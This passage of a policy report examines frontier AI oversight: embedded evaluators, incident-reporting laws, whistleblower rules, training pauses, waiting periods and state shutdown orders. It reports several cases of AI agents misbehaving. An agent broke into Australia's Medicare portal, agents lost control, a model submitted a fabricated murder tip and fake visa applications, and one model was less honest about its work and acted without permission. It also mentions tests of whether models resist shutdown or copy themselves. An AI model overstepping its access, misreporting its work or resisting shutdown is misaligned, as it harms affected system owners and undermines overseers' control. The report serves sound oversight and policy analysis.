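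OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they have a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. No agreed standard exists, but OpenAI had detailed proposals to work from. Apollo published its principles on September 30, and in October METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

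A developer has good reason to screen embedded evaluators, because each one is another insider who could leak secrets or have a password stolen. But screening them does not require the developer to choose which employees they may interview or to withhold all internal messages. OpenAI could start by sharing the messages of the teams that run tests and respond to alerts, which would cover last summer's failures without opening every conversation in the company.

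The larger gap is that none of the four assessments at OpenAI, as thezvi points out, is mainly meant to verify that the company follows its own safety practices. That was Amodei's first task for the evaluators. Three of the assessments look at how models behave, and Transluce examines the tests of that behaviour. A company could do well on all four and still ignore an alert or skip a promised safeguard.

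### Anthropic and the other developers

The closest comparison to Transluce's work at OpenAI is METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, though these were not the start of Anthropic's embedded programme. McCandlish says METR's project began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models either. It had more time than Transluce will have, and it could publish conclusions drawn from confidential data on unreleased models, although most of the key evidence was removed. Transluce will use an internal-only model directly but cannot publish what it finds with that model.

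Anthropic's pledge is broader than either arrangement because it includes ongoing access and covers the company's conduct as well as its models. To judge whether Anthropic keeps it, outsiders would need the same kinds of details about Anthropic that Transluce published about OpenAI, above all who selects the evaluators and what they are barred from publishing.

Apollo has also worked with Meta. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark that covered sabotage, attempts to escape oversight and awareness of being tested. Evaluating one model is a much narrower task than checking how Meta trains and uses its models. Google, Meta and xAI have nevertheless accepted the principle of outside auditing by signing the White House Accord.

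### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

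The voluntary accord's main contribution is to extend outside auditing to companies that had not pledged it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that dislikes its auditor can presumably hire another. By the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, OpenAI can point to signed contracts, but Transluce and Apollo will still be working.

The accord also leaves open what an auditor does. An accountant checks books against accepted rules, while most of OpenAI's assessors are researching questions that have no accepted test. Companies will probably need both kinds of work, and an agreement to do one shouldn't count as having done the other.

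### Rules that would outlast a pledge

If the law required outside assessments, a company could not end one when the findings became awkward. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. This gives companies and auditors more than a year to prepare, but it is far too late for a guardrail meant to be in place within six months.

California lawmakers have considered different ways to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment is quick to set up but is little evidence of an auditor's competence. Legal protection strongly encourages developers to seek certification, but it encourages them just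 as strongly to choose the most lenient certifier.

A November 2026 proposal, which also covers emergency shutdowns and 48-hour incident reports, would have California license auditors and assign them to companies. Assignment deals with the conflict of interest most directly, because auditors gain nothing by pleasing a company that doesn't choose them. This works best if the state also sets the fee and collects it from the companies. Licensing is the weak point, because California would have to judge expertise in a field without agreed methods. A strict exam could exclude some of the few people who can do the work, while an easy one would give poor auditors the state's approval.

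Developers could copy part of this without waiting for a law. Several could pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose the evaluators for each company. A company could still leave, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Whether enough evaluators exist

Recent projects suggest that roughly 30 full-time evaluators could answer ten main questions a year at each of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. METR's team at Anthropic was equal to about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks for one main question. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their project will take about 104 person-weeks for four claims, or 26 per claim. At about 27 person-weeks each, 50 questions would take about 1,350 person-weeks, or 30 people working 45 weeks a year. If the evaluators repeated every assessment after six months because the models had changed,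 they would need about 60 people.

Sixty people is not many for an industry of this size, but AI companies compete for the same people. A small group of organisations already does much of the work. METR has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has assessed models from OpenAI and Meta. Apollo has also published joint research with OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour. That experience helps Apollo understand the systems, but it means Apollo will be judging a company it has worked with closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules will become harder to apply if most qualified people have worked for a developer or alongside one.

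Outside testers also make mistakes. In August, OpenAI reported that two of its testing partners had found that their configurations let models act beyond the intended limits. ITPro has traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular. When several developers depend on one firm, one bad setup can affect them all.

There are probably enough evaluators for short, narrow assessments at the leading companies over the next six months, but probably too few for continuous assessment at every frontier developer, especially if state audits start to draw on the same people. AI agents can sort through transcripts, but the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that people still have to check the results. Until more evaluators are trained, those available would be most useful for examining how companies use their own models internally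 and how they respond to their own alerts, which are the areas outsiders currently see least.

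## Incident reporting

An incident reporting rule requires a company to tell someone outside it when a model causes harm or goes beyond its limits. It applies all year, whereas embedded evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them while they are there. Setting up the rule takes little more than a form, a deadline and staff to read the reports. The rule's value depends mostly on which events count as incidents and how quickly the company notices them.

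### From detection to shared lessons

A report passes through eight steps, and a delay at any of them holds up the rest.

1. **Detection.** A person or a monitoring tool notices that a model did something it should not have done.
2. **Classification.** The company decides whether the event meets the definition of an incident. Many events can drop out here, and California alleges that OpenAI never publicly reported most of the cases in which it lost control of agents.
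3. **Starting the clock.** The reporting clock is the time a company has to report. A law can start it at the event, at its discovery, or when the company concludes that the event qualifies.
4. **Delivery.** The company sends the report to a regulator, an emergency office or the owner of the affected system.
5. **Triage.** The recipient separates urgent reports from routine ones and passes each to someone who can act.
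6. **Warning.** The owners of affected systems learn what happened. Without a warning, they may see damage and not know its cause. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* mentions a partial outage in May of Wikidata, a database run by the Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed.
7. **Correction.** The developer fixes the cause, the owner closes any flaw the model used, and somebody checks both.
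8. **Shared lessons.** Other developers look for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

### What a useful report contains

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires an incident report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An official can log an incident with this information but can't do much about it. A more useful report would also name the model and the safeguards that were running, list the systems affected, and state whether the activity has stopped. It would also include the date the company discovered the incident, because the delay shows how well the company monitors its models.

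A company rarely knows all this on the first day, and waiting for a complete account can delay the report by weeks. It can instead send a short first report and correct it later, which SB 53 allows.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, often because of luck or somebody else's safeguard. In July 2026, an Anthropic model in an automated test submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia tip website. The site's spam filter caught it, and police say a person reviews every tip before an investigator sees it. AI Central takes these safeguards as a sign that the incident was overblown. The tip did no harm, but the safeguards that worked were not Anthropic's, and a more convincing tip might have passed the filter.

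SB 53 mostly excludes near misses, because nearly all its incident categories require an injury or worse. The law is narrower than the advice California received. According to *California Reframes AI Regulations*, an expert report recommended mandatory reporting of adverse events, partly to stop minor problems from growing into major ones. Developers could report serious incidents immediately and near misses in a monthly batch, so officials could look for patterns without treating every near miss as an emergency.

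### The rules compared

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Reporting clock | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026, three months after signing |
| California, November 2026 proposal | Any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt, among other events | 48 hours for most reports | Months to more than a year, if it passes |
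| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours from when the developer learns of it | In force from January 1, 2027, about a year after signing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
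| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Same definition | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, a year after the Act |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Security incidents involving a company's models | No fixed period reported | Announced at once, reporting system still under construction |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
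- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

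Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. This is a serious gap, because a warning would be most useful before the thief used the model.

California built the system quickly. The governor signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and the public can report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. All frontier developers must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For the largest companies, that penalty is small compared with the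 embarrassment of an incident.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline but keeps much the same threshold for reporting. A comparison by the accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists the same three kinds of dangerous conduct for both states: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

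EU law is vague about how soon companies must report incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, so their duty is clearer than that of other companies.

California's November proposal would change which incidents must be reported as well as the deadline for reporting them. In September, the governor had asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hackings (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the resulting proposal covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

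The proposal could miss the six-month limit by a wide margin. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect the day the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, so an early date is possible. Developers could adopt the 48-hour reporting deadline voluntarily in the meantime.

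### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government messages. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

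The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government was angrier about the delay, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that no notification came until September 10 (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

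OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. About 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and the other 29 passed afterwards.

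SB 53 would not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the cost was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts describe the agent getting around the portal's blocks but not deceiving OpenAI. New York's law probably would not have required one either. The EU's definition requires serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and neither seems to have occurred. It is also unclear whether EU law would apply to an internal model acting in Australia.

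The White House statement covers security incidents in general, so it would have covered this breach if it had come earlier. California's proposal would probably cover the breach too, but that depends on how lawmakers define loss of control. If the term means only that a model escapes its developer's environment, it might not include an agent that was allowed to use the internet and then broke into a website. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing unauthorised access to other people's systems as a reportable event.

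The table shows the latest date on which OpenAI could have reported the breach under each of these time limits, if all of them had applied and it had discovered the breach on August 12.

| Reporting clock, from discovery | Report due | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | August 12 | 55 |
| 48 hours | August 14 | 57 |
| 72 hours | August 15 | 58 |
| 15 days | August 27 | 70 |
| No clock (what happened) | September 10 | 84 |

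Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have brought the report forward by 13 days. Even an immediate report would have come almost eight weeks late, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies detect incidents sooner. Such a deadline may slightly reward slow detection, since a company that never searches its records never triggers it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a different incident had led it to review billions of agent runs.

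Starting the clock at the incident would not solve the problem either, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee described SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the law counts from discovery. Under the committee's version, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 3, about 40 days before the company documented the breach.

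A duty to look for incidents would help more. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards. A useful amendment would require developers to monitor training and test runs and to search past records at fixed intervals. If OpenAI had searched its records every 30 days and reported within 48 hours, Australia would have heard about the breach by July 20 at the latest, provided the search found it. Each report could also state how long detection took, so a regulator could see which companies were slow.

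Australia then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard after nine days. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the email. That delay was almost as long as the 13 days that the shorter California deadline would have saved. Governments can fix this within weeks by publishing one contact point for AI incidents and staffing it at all hours.

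Even a prompt report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the owners of affected systems. A reporting law should therefore require the developer to tell the regulator and warn the owner directly.

### The White House statement

The federal government announced its own incident reporting requirement after an incident on one of its websites. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. According to an official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the department processed none of the applications and no agency systems were compromised.

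The next day, Axios reported a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, that called reporting and repairing such incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days later, the head of the force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Companies therefore knew that the White House wanted them to report and repair incidents, but it was much less clear what the law required.

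The message still had some effect. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Developers also have reasons to cooperate with an administration that has already blocked some models through export controls. But officials who have to rely on this pressure can apply it unevenly, and companies can't tell in advance which events they must report.

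A working system could follow fairly soon. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run from October 15 to mid-February 2027, but the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

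Anthropic's disclosures that autumn had the same weakness as OpenAI's. The company took about two months or more to discover the false murder tip. It found the tip on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police nine days later, on October 7, which would have met California's 15-day deadline had it applied.

### How road-safety regulators got reports in ten days

An agency can act much faster when it already has the necessary power. Congress had long allowed the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to demand information from vehicle manufacturers. On June 29, 2021, NHTSA used that power to issue Standing General Order 2021-01, which required more than 100 companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance, which still need a person to supervise the driving. The order applied to crashes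 that a company learned about ten or more days after receiving it.

NHTSA required companies to report the more serious crashes, such as those that killed somebody or sent somebody to hospital, within one day of learning about them, and to send an update after ten days. Companies had to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles once a month. Unlike the White House statement, the order also carried civil penalties.

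In June 2022, almost a year after the order, NHTSA published its first data, covering 392 crashes of cars using driver assistance and 130 of self-driving vehicles. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had a large fleet and its cars automatically sent it crash data, so the count did not show that its cars were more dangerous. Manufacturers without such connections often depended on customers to tell them about crashes. NHTSA also warned that several companies might report the same crash, and that it did not have the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates.

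AI incident reports would have the same problem. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. A count of incidents also means little without the number of runs in which they could have happened. Developers should therefore report how many runs they searched and with what tools, along with the incidents they found.

Some companies also reported late or inaccurately. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and separately admitted filing a false report. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. NHTSA could pursue these cases because crashes leave witnesses,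 police records and damaged cars. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, so false reports would be harder to catch without auditors who can read those logs.

NHTSA amended the order several times. The 2025 version extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes, which reduced the reporting burden but gave the regulator less information. An agency can start with a broad order and narrow it once it sees which reports are useful, whereas a legislature would have to pass another law.

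No federal agency has comparable powers over AI developers in general. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports, which could produce a one-off account of past incidents within months. This power is poorly suited to urgent warnings, because the commission mainly uses it for studies and has no emergency team for AI. The NHTSA order is therefore good evidence for using an existing power where one fits, but weaker evidence that the White House could quickly create a similar system for AI.

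### Whistleblowers

A company can misclassify an incident or decide not to report it, and often only its employees will know. Whistleblower protection helps those employees inform the authorities themselves. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

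An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them without the report. This protects employees more strongly than a general promise not to retaliate.

But the law covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices a breach may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Even a covered employee reporting the Medicare breach would have had trouble showing a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a foreign government or a journalist.

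California's November proposal would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Contractors matter because outside firms run many of the tests in which agents have caused trouble. Developers could make the same change within weeks, without a law, by adding it to their contracts and telling staff that they may report any loss of control to the authorities. This could shorten delays like the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email, but it would not help with an incident that nobody has noticed.

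### Overload, secrets and silence

A lower threshold would produce more reports, and officials could miss an urgent one among thousands of trivial ones. Incidents recorded in the public AI Incident Database already rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of mostly minor events in September, which suggests the number of reports could get much larger.

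Suppose an agency received 20,000 short reports a year. At 15 minutes each, a first reading would take 5,000 hours, a year's work for about three full-time people. Investigating every report for two working days would take about 180 people. The agency could therefore avoid overload by investigating selectively rather than refusing reports. A standard form would let software sort them by whether the activity is continuing, whether an outside system is affected and whether anyone is in danger. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), counts triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

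Companies also worry that a leaked report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers exploit a flaw that has not yet been fixed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider these risks before passing reports on. This gives companies less reason to withhold details, but outsiders learn little. The state's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, and because there are so few frontier developers, even those may have to be vague to avoid identifying a company. The state could publish a fuller account of each incident after the flaw is fixed, with genuine trade secrets removed.

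Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. California sued OpenAI within months of the company's public report on the Hugging Face breach, and other developers may conclude that openness gives prosecutors evidence. A company that expects to be punished for every incident it finds also has less reason to look for them. But complete immunity would let a careless developer escape responsibility by reporting the incident.

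Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could reduce fines for near misses that a developer finds and reports promptly, and impose larger fines for concealment. Victims would keep their right to sue. The terms would need care, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has more at stake than a pilot reporting an honest mistake, and more control over the records of what happened.

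## Waiting periods, pauses and emergency shutdowns

A company that reports an incident may still be running the model that caused it, because stopping the model is a separate decision. The word "pause" can refer to several decisions. A developer can delay a release, pause training, or observe a waiting period, a fixed time when it may not use a new model in research on that model's successors. A developer or a government can also shut down a model that is already running.

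| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | What continues | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | A bad test result or a missing safeguard | Developer | Customers' access to the new model | Internal use, other training | The fault is fixed or the safeguard is ready |
| Training pause | An incident, or security that lags behind the models | Developer | The training runs it names | Customers' use of released models, often smaller runs | The developer is satisfied with its repairs |
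| Waiting period | A more capable model finishes training | Developer, or a law | The new model's work on its successors | Sales, safety work, research with older models | The days run out, unless someone extends them |
| Emergency shutdown | Imminent catastrophic danger | Developer first, then the state if a law allows it | The model, or its dangerous functions, on computers the developer or its cloud providers control | Copies elsewhere, other models | The danger passes or a court lifts the order |

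A developer can delay a release or pause training within a day, since it only has to stop doing something. Making a waiting period reliable takes perhaps a few weeks, because staff need a way to see which model each research task uses. In most places, a government shutdown order would need a new law.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and early signs that GPT-6 Astra could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, stage more attacks on its own systems and expand monitoring. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence that restarting the largest planned run would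 be safe. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

Two weeks of repairs did not close every gap. About a month later, on September 20, came the training run in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that users' images leaked as a result. By September 25, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. AP reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, so OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met the condition.

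According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI did safety and security work during the September pause, at what the company called "a real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing how long the pause lasted and how much computing power stood idle. The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 doesn't show when the pause ended, because OpenAI may have built it from a model the pause did not cover.

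The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

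This is a good example of a release delay working. Internal tests found a fault, and customers never received the model. But delaying release doesn't reduce the risk from internal use, where a model that exceeds its instructions may have access to more sensitive systems than a customer could give it.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, although no incident prompted it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait beyond January if its work on safety and security has not gone far enough by then. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Readers can infer little about the danger from that total unless Anthropic also discloses how serious the issues were.

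Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned and hostile article, the release pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The company still launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Postponing pretraining affects models that customers would receive months later.

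In late October, a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to better protect its weights. Some critics suspect that it simply missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against this. A company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the explanation deserves more weight than one in a blog post. The delay may also have been convenient, and an evaluator with access to the training schedule could determine whether it was.

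### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Amodei thinks current models cannot achieve full recursive self-improvement, which means building their successors without human involvement, but may be able to soon. Each model could speed up work on the next until people no longer have time to study one before it helps build another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control.

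Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait on November 30. It does not apply to safety work, and the company may lengthen it. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

A simple calculation shows how much time a waiting period adds. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the older model does. During a wait of W days, researchers keep working with the older model, so they still do W days' worth of work. With the new model, the same work would have taken W/s days. The wait therefore delays the successor by

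W − W/s = W × (1 − 1/s) days.

This assumes that building the successor with the older model alone would take longer than W days.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 25% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed | Delay if it makes research ten times as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
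| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

The last column shows how many times a year a model could help build its successor if research and training took no time. The actual number would be much lower today.

A waiting period therefore slows research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as the danger the wait is meant to address grows. People who doubt that self-improvement will ever be rapid have less reason to object to a waiting period than to a general pause. At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait is mostly useful as a trial and as time to study the new model. It would be a weak limit if research ever became nearly automatic.

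### The legal version

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. This "speed limit" is one of his five principles for legislation. He has proposed starting with 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

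A separate principle would let a qualified agency block training or deployment when a model is too capable for its safeguards, even if it poses no imminent danger. The waiting period is easier to apply because it requires only a date and a record of how the company used the model, not a correct measurement of the danger.

Lawmakers would still have to settle some difficult definitions. A developer could spread one large improvement across several models, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most research will mix the two. It suggests that auditors could learn to recognise when a model is assisting AI research, but recommends dropping the exceptions if companies exploit them.

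AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait of perhaps nine months, which would allow at most one or two generations a year. Customers would then probably use each model before it could help build its successor, so the public would have time to discover its faults. The group also proposes two other ways to slow development:

- The government could temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, for instance by requiring developers to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
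- It could require them to spend at least 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving about 5 percent for making models more capable.

The group believes the US government could impose some limits of this kind with very little practical preparation, but legal authority is a separate question.

OpenAI published a looser proposal on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before models pass successive capability thresholds. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its private code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.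 The proposal does not explain who would enforce the thresholds.

### California's proposed shutdown order

A waiting period leaves existing models running. In November 2026, California's government proposed letting state officials order a dangerous model shut down. CalMatters notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" requirement two years earlier. He asked for new recommendations after the incidents in the summer of 2026.

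The developer would remain responsible for containing its own models, and officials would step in if it refused to act or could not. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would then have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, if one function of a model were dangerous, disabling that function might be enough, and hospitals or businesses that rely on the model could keep using the rest of it.

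The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to comply until a judge intervened. Officials would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

A shutdown order is only useful if the company knows how to carry it out. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, agents and access to the model. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers could start this work now and have a rehearsed shutdown procedure within a few months, which would be useful even if the legislature never passed the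 other measures.

California cannot issue such orders yet. The recommendations are not binding, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to develop AI, but that needs legislation too.

Federal proposals differ mainly in when a judge gets involved. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a July 2026 bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would instead have the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand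 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's explanation of this design. Going to court first better protects developers against a mistaken or political order. However, OpenAI's agents did much of their damage within three days in July, and a court might need longer than that to hear a case about unfamiliar technology.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. This power suits a model with lasting faults better than an emergency, because the Commission normally has to gather evidence and hear the developer first. It also applies to the EU market, so it would not stop a training run in California.

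### Why a shutdown cannot recall copied weights

A shutdown order requires whoever controls the computers to switch the model off. OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for a model whose weights they keep private. They can cut off customers, revoke agents' credentials and stop the programs that run the model.

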